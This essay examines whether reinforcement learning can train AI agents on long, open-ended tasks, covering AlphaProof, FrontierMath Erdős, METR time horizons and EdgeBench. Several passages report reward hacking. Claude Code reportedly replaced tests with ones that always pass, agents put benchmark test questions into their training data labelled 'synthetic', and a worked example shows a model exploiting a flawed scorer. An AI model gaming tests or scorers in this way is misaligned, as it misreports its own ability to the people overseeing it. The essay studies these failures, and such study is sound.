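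*Discovering Faster Matrix Multiplication Algorithms with Reinforcement Learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turns the search for faster ways to multiply matrices into a game. A three-dimensional table of numbers represents the multiplication task. Each move subtracts a pattern built from three lists of numbers and stands for one multiplication. The player wins when every entry in the table is zero, and the moves then give a correct method. In the 4×4 case, each list has 16 entries, and each entry is a whole number from −2 to 2, so there are 5^48, or about 3.6 × 10^33, possible moves at every step, compared with at most 362 in Go.

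A random player would almost never reach zero. The researchers therefore chose some moves at random and added up their patterns to produce a starting table with a known solution. They could make as many of these examples as they wanted, and AlphaTensor trained on them alongside its own games. A game that ran out of moves received a penalty based on how much work remained, so AlphaTensor got partial credit for unfinished games. The network suggested a small sample of moves for the tree search to consider, so the search never had to list all 10^33 possible moves.

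AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices using 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In 2025, AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which language models propose and revise programs, found a method that uses 48 and works for complex numbers. In both cases, a computer can check a proposed method exactly and quickly.

A proof is harder to check than a multiplication method unless the proof is written in a formal language. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a program that searches for proofs in Lean one step at a time. Lean immediately rejects an invalid step, and after a valid one it displays what remains to be proved. This feedback shows whether a step is allowed, but not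 whether it is useful.

To give the program early rewards, the developers used a language model to translate about a million problems into roughly 80 million formal statements of varying difficulty. Many translations were inaccurate, but the program could still earn a reward by proving or disproving the resulting statements.

When AlphaProof couldn't solve a problem, it generated many variants, such as special cases and simplified versions, and trained on those. Solving some of the variants made it better at others, until it could sometimes solve the original. This is the same idea as the curriculum on star graphs, except that the program produces the easier tasks itself.

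At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. People first translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof then took two to three days for each solution, whereas contestants get four and a half hours for three problems. The result shows that training on suitable easier variants can make a very hard problem solvable, though such variants may not exist for every problem.

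### Open problems under a fixed budget

Epoch AI tested language models on 68 conjectures that, unlike olympiad problems, nobody had solved when the test began, and it published the failures as well. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the conjectures, nearly all of which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose those he considered the most interesting and difficult. Each had to be a problem whose solution, if a human found it, would merit a paper in a leading journal.

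The model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It can run programs and consult a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but it has no internet access or human help. A separate program checks that the model has proved the exact statement without adding assumptions.

Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models solved none. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the two solutions cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours. The whole run cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solution.

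Astra had a larger budget than planned. Its price wasn't yet public, so the researchers used an older model's price, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra's failed attempts therefore actually cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and excluded a third solution, which had cost $405. They note that a model given accurate information about its remaining budget might have worked differently.

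Epoch AI ran Astra again with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, including the main run, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The five solutions cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 each. These extra attempts didn't follow the fixed protocol, so Epoch AI doesn't count them towards the model's score.

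Problem 1 asks how small the largest of n positive whole numbers can be if every selection of them must have a different sum. The powers of two have this property. For example, 1, 2, 4 and 8 give 16 different sums, counting zero for the empty selection. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be arbitrarily small. It did so without working up through a list of easy variants during the test, and the Lean proof check had no partial credit for getting close.

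The probability of success varied widely between problems. Two of the conjectures were solved in every attempt, while 56 others remained unsolved after a total of 172 attempts. But that is only about three attempts each, and a problem with a 30% chance of success per attempt would remain unsolved after three attempts about a third of the time. Adamczewski and Bloom expect that more spending would produce more solutions, and they call for a systematic test of this.

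Requiring a Lean proof probably lowers the scores. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture in May 2026, the written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof used. A model may therefore find the right argument but run out of money before formalising it.

An earlier project had a similar success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search program on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine of them, or 2.5%. Those statements included easier variants and parts of problems, and the program unambiguously solved only four problems.

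Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the number of problems solved by anyone had risen to 17 of the 68 by October 29, 2026, with many of the solutions coming from a single OpenAI release. A low score on a $300 budget was therefore a poor guide to what a newer model with more resources could do within two months.

### Verified and claimed results from OpenAI

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to the company's account, as summarised in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and most of the results came from one fixed procedure that used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result.

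A day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others to fix proofs, assumptions and citations.

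About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, so a computer has checked their logic. People have to check the rest. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of them to be correct or fixable but some to contain serious errors. Checking is slow because some of the papers are very hard to follow. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who, as a journal editor, would have thrown one of them "straight into the bin".

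Even a Lean proof guarantees only the formal statement it proves. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

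The dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is about which statement was proved. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists in a precise mathematical sense, which it described as part of another famous prize problem. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean proof establishes a weaker kind of existence, which the problem's official description explicitly excludes. A group of physicists has since released the full 1,147-page manuscript. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit describes their assessments of its further claims as highly incomplete.

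It is also unclear how much the model found by itself. Two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes allege that OpenAI used their data and ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing, which the company denies. Experts also told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in an earlier set of ten, from August, used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. A search that starts from a nearly complete human argument is much shorter than one that starts from the problem alone.

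If each family of results answered one of the 4,000 problems, the success rate would be about 9%. The true rate is uncertain because one family may cover several problems and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. According to Infobae, some mathematicians also suspect that the model generated some of the questions itself. If so, it could have avoided questions it had little chance of answering.

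The three hours per result also exclude time spent on unsuccessful attempts. If every problem took three hours and 372 of the 4,000 led to a published result, each published result would have taken about 32 hours. That would still be very little time for research mathematics. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained the model, so we can't tell from these results how much of its ability came from reinforcement learning.

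### The missing failures

Companies and researchers seldom publish their failed projects. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on this problem in his field: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model couldn't solve. Without records of failures, nobody can calculate how often a large search succeeds.

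*DeepSeek-R1* is a useful exception because it reports failures, but even published failures can be hard to interpret. Besides the unsuccessful tree search, it reports that early reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME, while larger models improved a lot. However, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics later reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for its standard instruction-tuned version. A reader who knew only about the early runs might have concluded that models of this size can't learn this way.

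The systems below are mostly successful projects. They show how a search of a very large space can get started, but other projects may have had the same advantages and failed.

| System | Search space | Source of early reward | How it narrowed the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | About 10^170 legal positions | Wins against itself | Value network and tree search over likely moves |
| Go-Explore | Hundreds of precise actions between rewards | Game points, after a systematic search for new situations | Return to saved situations |
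| OpenAI Five | About 20,000 decisions with at least 8,000 actions each | Self-play and points for useful events | Hand-chosen rewards and a simplified game |
| AlphaStar | About 10^26 actions per step | Self-play after imitation of human games | Staying close to human strategies |
| DeepSeek's tree search | Reasoning steps in ordinary text | Correct final answers | Limited continuations and a value model, without lasting success |
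| AlphaTensor | Up to 3.6 × 10^33 moves per step | Artificial examples with known solutions, and partial credit | Network that suggests a few moves |
| AlphaProof | Lean proofs with no fixed length | Easier statements and variants | Tree search with a check of every step |
| GPT-6 Astra on Erdős problems | Lean proofs with no fixed length | None for partial solutions during the test | Prior training, published papers and Lean's error messages |
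| OpenAI's unreleased model | Written proofs, some also in Lean | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

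## The argument that search stalls on open-ended work

A low success rate on hard problems today doesn't show that training will never raise it. Some critics argue, however, that on long, open-ended work it can't, because the training would never get started. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each further decision multiplies the number of possible attempts, so work that takes weeks has an enormous number of them.
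2. Training strengthens only solutions that the model already comes close to producing.
3. Open-ended work offers few reliable checks along the way, so a model gets no credit for a promising start.
4. A model will therefore almost never succeed at such work, and training on it never starts.

The number of possible attempts matters least to the argument, because the wait for a first success depends on how much probability the model already gives to good attempts. The argument also assumes, though the list leaves this out, that nothing the model learns elsewhere will raise its chance of success enough for training to begin. If practice on shorter tasks raised that chance from one in a million to one in a hundred, training on the long task could begin. Most of the disagreement is about whether this can happen.

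### The exchange about months-long theorems

The clearest version of the argument comes from a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, which Thane Ruthenis started in March 2025 with the post *A Bear Case*. Ruthenis predicts that reinforcement learning will make language models reliable tools for certain fixed tasks but won't help much where results are hard to verify.

In the comments, Ruthenis argues that this applies even to mathematics. A computer can check whether a formal proof is valid, but not whether a conjecture is useful or which smaller problem is worth solving first. Ruthenis then asks for the opinion of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, a forecast of very fast progress.

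Kokotajlo apparently replied that long tasks would teach these skills indirectly. A model trained on a list of simple lemmas, the small results that go into a larger proof, won't learn which lemmas are worth proving, but a model trained on theorems that take months of exploration has to learn this to succeed.

Ruthenis, who appears from the wording to have written the answer, calls this a catch-22. A model that is bad at choosing smaller problems gives almost no probability to any line of reasoning that proves the theorem, so it might need a million attempts of a million tokens each to get one good answer. Ruthenis compares this to DeepSeek's failed tree search, but the difficulty of judging half-finished answers explains that failure better than the number of options does.

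At $1 per million tokens, a million such attempts would cost $1 million. A large company could pay that for one important theorem, but getting a first success on each of 1,000 theorems would cost $1 billion.

Kokotajlo's side of the exchange then proposes that companies could get around the problem by doubling both the number of training tasks and their average length every six months, so that each stage prepares the model for the next. Starting from one-hour tasks, this schedule would reach tasks that take a working month, about 170 hours, in less than four years.

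Ruthenis predicts that this "will somehow not work", probably because models will be unable to handle tasks beyond a certain length.

The growth in possible attempts doesn't support the prediction that search stalls on open-ended work. Suppose a model completes half of its tasks at the current length, and doubling the length squares its chance of success. It would still complete a quarter of the longer tasks, which is enough for training to continue. As in the curriculum proof, gradual lengthening works as long as the model can become reliable at each length before moving on.

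Ruthenis gives a separate reason to expect search to stall on open-ended work. On this view, a language model represents a problem by combining memorised patterns, and this stops working when a task involves many connected details that are specific to it. Overcoming the limit would require a completely different internal representation, which the model would have practically no chance of stumbling on. Ruthenis believes that current training only draws out abilities the model already has.

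That is a claim about how language models work, and the exchange contains little direct evidence for it. The controlled experiments count against a strict version, since models learned puzzles they had never solved before once training included suitable easier tasks or partial credit. But those puzzles were tiny compared with a month of research. The prediction is also hard to refute because it includes no task length or date. Agents have since completed much longer tasks than they could in March 2025, but companies haven't disclosed enough to show how much of the improvement came from training on gradually longer tasks.

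### Rare successes and graded problems

Another commenter disputes the premise that training can use only solutions close to the model's most likely answer. The commenter cites the "language monkeys" paper, in which researchers gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each mathematics problem. Even Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, did surprisingly well with that many attempts. The commenter concludes that a series of steadily harder problems could "stretch whatever wisdom a model implicitly holds from pretraining implausibly far".

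How the results improved helps explain why a graded series might work. The negative logarithm of the average pass rate across the whole set fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts, much slower than the exponential improvement on a single problem. This happens when problems differ widely in difficulty and many have a very low chance of success.

For example, suppose a model's success probability is 1/10 on one group of problems, 1/100 on a second, 1/1,000 on a third, and 1/10,000 on a fourth. Each tenfold increase in attempts per problem makes the model likely to solve another group. If training on one group makes the next one easier, the trainer may never need 10,000 attempts per problem.

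The small model's successes are weaker evidence about long tasks, because some may be lucky guesses at short numerical answers. Attempts at school-style problems are also cheap, whereas 10,000 attempts at a single long task would cost $1.2 million if each took 12 hours and cost $120, as in the earlier example.

A graded series also works only if skills carry over from one stage to the next. Kokotajlo expects training on many different tasks to produce a general ability to pursue long-term goals. Ruthenis had expected reasoning models to discover a compact method that would let them reason for any length of time. Instead, according to Ruthenis, each new model reasons for somewhat longer before reaching another limit. If agents behave the same way, each extension may need much more compute than the last.

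One commenter suggests training on competitive games, because a program can easily check who won and trainers can make the games as difficult as they like. Another points out that a model that writes out its reasoning can in principle carry out almost any computation, so training amounts to searching for programs from a good starting point. However, a model may have almost no chance of writing a program that it is able to express. Self-play avoids this difficulty in games, but it's unclear how much learning to win them would improve a model's ability to do research.

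Another commenter offers a test for which long tasks a graded series might cover. Suppose Alice is halfway through a project and her employer replaces her with Bob, who is equally capable but new to the work. If Bob can continue after a short conversation and a look at Alice's notes, the project is a sequence of shorter tasks. The commenter expects future models to manage this kind of work, but not projects that depend on an understanding built up over weeks.

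In the earlier example of a 12-hour task in four parts, the agent needs far less search to succeed if it can save its progress and a verifier can check each part. Ruthenis doubts that many real projects divide so neatly, and adds that knowing what to write down for Bob is a difficult skill.

### What open-endedness adds to length

A game of Go can take 200 moves, but it isn't open-ended because the rules define every legal move, the game ends at a definite point, and one player wins. Open-ended work may lack all three features, and each missing feature causes a different problem for training.

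If nobody can list the possible actions, the agent has to propose them itself, and it can't learn from any it never proposes. An agent speeding up a company's website, for example, could rewrite a database query, rent a faster server, remove an unused feature, or ask which pages matter most.

Developers have tended to rely more on human guidance as the range of possible actions grows. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, language models start from human text, and robotics researchers often design detailed rewards and collect human demonstrations. But robots also learn slowly because every physical attempt takes time, so the pattern can't be attributed to the range of actions alone.

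Delayed effects make it harder to learn from a result. If the agent picks the wrong database in the first week, the website may run well until traffic increases two months later. By then, the agent has made thousands of other decisions, most of them unrelated to the failure. An outcome reward lowers the probability of the good decisions along with the bad one, and it may take many attempts for these errors to average out.

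The lack of a reliable verifier can do even more damage, because it affects what the agent learns from its apparent successes. A set of tests checks only some of what a person wants a program to do. Ruthenis mentions complaints that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had replaced tests with ones that always pass.

### A hundred false successes for each true one

Suppose a model finds a true solution to a long task once in a million attempts, and the scoring program has a flaw that the model exploits once in 10,000 attempts. Both results earn a reward of 1. In a million attempts, training rewards an average of one true success and 100 false ones.

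The model also finds the flaw first, after about 10,000 attempts on average. Training then makes the exploit more common, so it is rewarded more often. Once the model uses it in almost every attempt, nearly all the answers in a GRPO group have the same reward. A true solution then gets the same reward as a false one, so training does not favor it.

Even an ideal training method would produce the wrong behaviour. The target policy described earlier multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results. With β = 0.05, this factor is about 485 million for both the true solution and the exploit. The model would use the exploit about 99% of the time and solve the task about 1% of the time, up from one in a million. Anyone who looked only at the score would think that the model had mastered the task.

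Longer tasks can make the problem worse, because an exploit doesn't necessarily get longer with the task. The table uses an assumed 50% chance of success at each step of a true solution, and an assumed one-in-10,000 chance of using the exploit however long the task is.

| Steps in a true solution | Chance of a true solution | False successes for each true one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
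| 20 | about 1 in a million | 100 |
| 30 | about 1 in a billion | 100,000 |

With ten steps, most rewards would go to true solutions, so training would probably work. With 30 steps, there would be about 100 false successes for each true one, even if a second check caught 99.9% of the exploits.

The example assumes that nobody repairs the scorer. A developer who read the first rewarded attempt would probably find the flaw and could fix it before the model learned to rely on it. But the next flaw might be harder to spot. True solutions would earn most of the rewards in the 20-step case only if the chance of an attempt exploiting any remaining flaw were below one in a million.

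Agents do find such flaws. In his newsletter issue *ImportAI 449*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a benchmark in which agents train other language models. Some agents loaded the test questions and used them as training data. Others put test questions into their own scripts and labelled them as "synthetic" examples. The researchers noticed many of these cases, but the scores alone would have made the cheating look like progress.

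### Training on parts of the work

A company can avoid searching for a complete solution by training an agent on shorter tasks and combining the skills later. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks this is already happening. In *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (2025), he contrasts current training, which uses 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer to a mathematics or programming problem, with proposals to train on attempts of one million to 100 million tokens.

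Lambert is "slightly on the side of pessimism" about those longer attempts. The training method would have to assign credit for a single final reward across millions of tokens, and it would have to learn from attempts that began under an older version of the policy. Lambert considers the first problem harder. He also worries that with such rare rewards, training could change many intermediate steps in undesirable ways that are hard to detect.

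He draws a comparison with complex robotics, where the best methods don't learn the whole task from a final reward. The research he has in mind also requires many attempts, often in simulators running in parallel. The harder a real task is, the less likely a trainer can repeat it thousands of times.

Lambert therefore accepts most of the premises about long tasks with rare rewards, but he doesn't conclude that agents will be unable to do them. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, can use millions of tokens per request. OpenAI says it trained the agent on tasks that required a browser and programming tools. Lambert infers that training made the agent more reliable at the individual steps, and that prompting and longer running times produced the complete behaviour. This inference is plausible, but it rests on a short description by OpenAI.

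He also gives a reason to doubt his own pessimism. Researchers once expected that progress in mathematics and programming would require process rewards, but simpler training on final results worked better. The same could happen with longer tasks. To get started, he recommends carefully choosing the first attempts a model trains on, though it's unclear whether that would prepare it for much larger reinforcement learning runs.

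### Paying for better training environments

A training environment consists of a task, the software in which the agent works, and a way to score the result. If existing environments are poor, better ones might provide the missing checks and allow a sudden jump in ability. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that such a jump is unlikely. Redwood expects better environments to drive a substantial part of future progress, but thinks they already account for much of the recent trend. Companies keep finding such improvements, and progress would have slowed without them.

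This argument counts against a sudden acceleration, but it doesn't support the claim that training will stall. Redwood Research notes that if the 2025 trend merely continues, within three years there would be agents that can complete half of month-long tasks, provided the tasks are self-contained and easy to verify. That condition excludes much open-ended work. Redwood Research expects usefulness in real work to lag behind, though it thinks agents at that level would still be very useful.

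By its estimates, a company with $1 billion to spend on environments could buy a million at $1,000 each, or 100,000 at $10,000 each. Training on one hard programming task might cost $10 to $1,000 in compute, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each.

A budget of 1,000 attempts is enough only if the model already succeeds now and then. At the same prices and a success probability of one in a million, the first success would cost between $100,000 and $1 million. These estimates are consistent with the premise that training needs occasional early successes. That need not stop progress, because a company that can afford a million environments can choose tasks near the limit of what its model can do.

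Models might eventually build the environments themselves. Redwood Research guesses that to do so they would need to complete day-long tasks at least 80% of the time, a level it expected them to reach in about three years. It predicts gradual improvement, since models will help people build environments well before they can build them alone. It is also sceptical that a rumoured advance in verification at OpenAI would help much outside mathematics, and guesses that the advance is worth less than three months of progress in programming.

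### Skills that nobody trained in advance

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, observes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies pay for environments that teach models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't. This problem remains even if training succeeds on every task it covers.

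Patel's example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel argues that a company would have to train the model again for the next laboratory's slides, and again for the next small task. In his view, human workers are valuable because they learn such tasks from experience and a few words of advice.

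Redwood Research's prices give a rough idea of the cost. If a laboratory had 1,000 such tasks of its own and each needed a $1,000 environment, the environments would cost $1 million before any training. Many users can share the cost of an environment for a web browser, but not the cost of one for a single laboratory's way of preparing slides. Patel accepts that it makes sense to train common skills once and share them.

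The example is less convincing if a model can use in-context learning, which means learning a local task from instructions and a few sample slides without changing its parameters. Patel describes this ability as powerful but unfinished, and expects learning on the job to develop just as gradually. He thought companies would probably release an early version in 2026 and that reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

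Patel objects to the assumption that enough separately trained skills add up to a job. His objection doesn't depend on a first success being too rare to find, since the macrophage task is short, has clear answers and would be easy to train. Ruthenis later raised a version of the same objection. In 2025, Ruthenis doubted that much longer reasoning would solve mathematics and accepted that a solution might invalidate the other predictions. By 2026, *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* described models as clearly on track to become superhuman at mathematics and hacking, but still poor at generalising and in need of far more data than people. Ruthenis now argues that reinforcement learning works only where rewards are easy to verify, and that the resulting skills don't carry over to other fields.

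## How agents have done on long and open-ended tasks

Ruthenis predicted in 2025 that training language models on longer and longer tasks would eventually stop working. Since then, agents have learned to complete much longer software tasks, at least when a program can check the result. They do far worse on work that people have to judge, and there is less evidence about that kind of work.

### How long a task agents can finish

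METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. It pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages their successful times, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. The agent usually works several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

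GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. *AI Doubling Rate* lists METR's values for later models that year, up to 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was wide, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, because only 14 of the 170 tasks took people eight hours or more. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks, including 31 that took people at least eight hours. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 then fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

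The new tasks soon became too easy to measure the best models reliably, too. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives an estimated time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

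METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and come without uncertainty intervals, so they are only a rough guide.

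### Whether failures build up at a constant rate

Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent might have the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. This simple model of the results uses the formula q^H, with H counted in minutes instead of steps. If h is the 50% time horizon, the model gives a chance of 2^(−t/h) of completing a task of length t.

METR also reports an 80% time horizon, which can be used to test the model. Setting 2^(−t/h) to 0.8 gives t = 0.32h, so if the model is right, the 80% horizon should always be about a third of the 50% one.

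| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original tasks) | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (first estimate) | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 h or more | 5 h 9 min or more | 4 h |

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the measured value for Opus 4.5, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the one for Mythos. The prediction is too high in all three cases. For 27-minute tasks, Ord's model gives Opus 4.5 a 94% chance of success, but METR's curve gives 80%, so the agent failed about three times as often as predicted.

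Noise could explain part of the gap. If the true 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 were at the bottom of its interval, the predicted 80% horizon would be 35 minutes, close to the measured 27. But the measured 80% horizon is shorter than predicted for all three models.

A better explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, six attempts would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. So an agent's success depends mostly on whether the task contains something it can't do.

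When tasks differ in difficulty, the 80% horizon is shorter relative to the 50% horizon, even if each task has a constant failure rate. If an agent's chance of success halves with every hour of task length on half the tasks and with every ten hours on the other half, its 50% horizon is about 2.6 hours and its 80% horizon is about 38 minutes. That is about a quarter of the 50% horizon, compared with about a third if all tasks had the same failure rate.

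This matters for the stall argument because, under a constant failure rate, an agent's chance of success falls exponentially with task length. By Ord's formula, an agent with a five-hour horizon would complete one 40-hour task in 256. The flatter curve that fits both of Opus 4.5's horizons would put the success rate at nearly one in four. METR had too few long tasks to confirm that figure. Because it is an average, the agent's chance on the hardest 40-hour tasks could still be close to zero, and training on those tasks would then have almost no successes to reinforce.

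### What the time horizons leave out

METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, need no outside context, and can be scored by a program. The people whose completion times METR used were new to each task, like a recent hire or a freelancer, so an experienced employee might be a good deal faster. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

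In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that these faults leave the measure almost meaningless. He quotes METR's list of ways its tasks differ from real work: the agents don't have to deal with other agents, rarely have to use a limited resource sparingly, and seldom face serious consequences for a mistake. He also objects that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample.

Those are good reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do 12 hours of any job. They count less against the trend, since METR gave older and newer models the same kinds of task. The tasks also can't be split into independent pieces, so the results show progress on work in which later steps depend on earlier ones. METR's typical example of a task that takes hours is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes new problems, and it wouldn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics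 problems as a 1,000-hour task.

Agents that exploit the scoring program can distort the measurement. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag such runs, which several people then review. A few missed exploits would greatly lengthen the measured horizon, because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose Opus 4.5's true horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes, but it tricks the scorer in a fifth of the runs it would otherwise fail. It would then appear to succeed half the time on tasks of about 11.5 hours, 2.4 times its true horizon.

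### Learning in the course of a task

*EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) tracks how an agent's score changes as it works, whereas METR's tests mostly record whether the agent succeeded. Its 134 tasks cover science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games, and each runs for at least 12 hours. Human experts needed an estimated 57 hours per task on average, and up to 320.

Agents receive two kinds of feedback. They can run their own tests and simulations as often as they like, and they can submit their work to a separate program that holds tests or grading criteria they can't see. Depending on the task, the program returns a score, a verdict or a diagnosis of what is wrong. Agents may have to wait between submissions.

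ByteDance gave each of five models three 12-hour runs per task. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average score, 51.3 out of 100. ByteDance found that the average of the best scores so far followed the same S-curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to training runs, except that it starts from zero and uses hours of work instead of training compute. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted scores for the remaining 5.5 hours to within one point on average.

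The researchers explain the shape by treating a task as a network of small achievements, each of which makes its neighbours easier. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slows again at the end because little is left to achieve. They also assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount the agent has to search, so reaching each further step means multiplying the time by a constant factor. On this account, the exponential growth of the search space produces diminishing returns rather than a complete halt. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between the second and fourth hours, but only 0.4 between the tenth and twelfth.

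The close fit only weakly supports that theory, because a best score can't go down and an average over 134 tasks is bound to be smooth. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost equally well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39. Scores on single tasks often stayed flat for hours and then jumped, and the researchers expect the curve not to fit tasks with a severe bottleneck.

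They also claim that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. They measured it by the points each model gained in two hours on 18 tasks, chosen because all the models scored about the same on their first attempt, roughly 7 points. The gain grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Newer models didn't always submit more often, but a larger share of their submissions improved the score. The trend rests on a small, selected set of tasks, and the gain can't keep doubling for long because scores are capped at 100.

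One experiment separated the benefit of learning during a run from the benefit of having more chances to get lucky. Opus 4.8 had 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, either in one continuous run or in six separate two-hour runs with nothing carried over. The continuous run scored 43.0 on average, compared with 36.1 for the best of the six. This resembles the combination lock, where the learner that noted what went wrong did far better than the one that tried again blindly.

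In one 12-hour run, an agent had to reproduce a published analysis of gravitational waves. Only 27 of its 224 submissions noticeably raised its best score. But the judge scored each component separately, so the agent could see that its estimates of the source's motion were the main weakness. It worked on those for an hour and raised that component's score from 64 to 89. Its overall score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over the run.

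This learning doesn't change the model's parameters. The agent keeps it in notes, files and the text it can still see, and the next run starts without them. EdgeBench therefore can't show whether reinforcement learning on 12-hour tasks would work. It does show that feedback during an attempt can raise its chance of success, which would give such training more successful attempts to reinforce.

ByteDance and its outside experts also built informative feedback into every task in the benchmark. Many real projects offer nothing like it, and the lack of such feedback in open-ended work is a premise of the stall argument.

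### Work with less clear standards of success

Some tasks leave the agent free to try anything but have a precise measure of success. One is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. By 2026, volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise.

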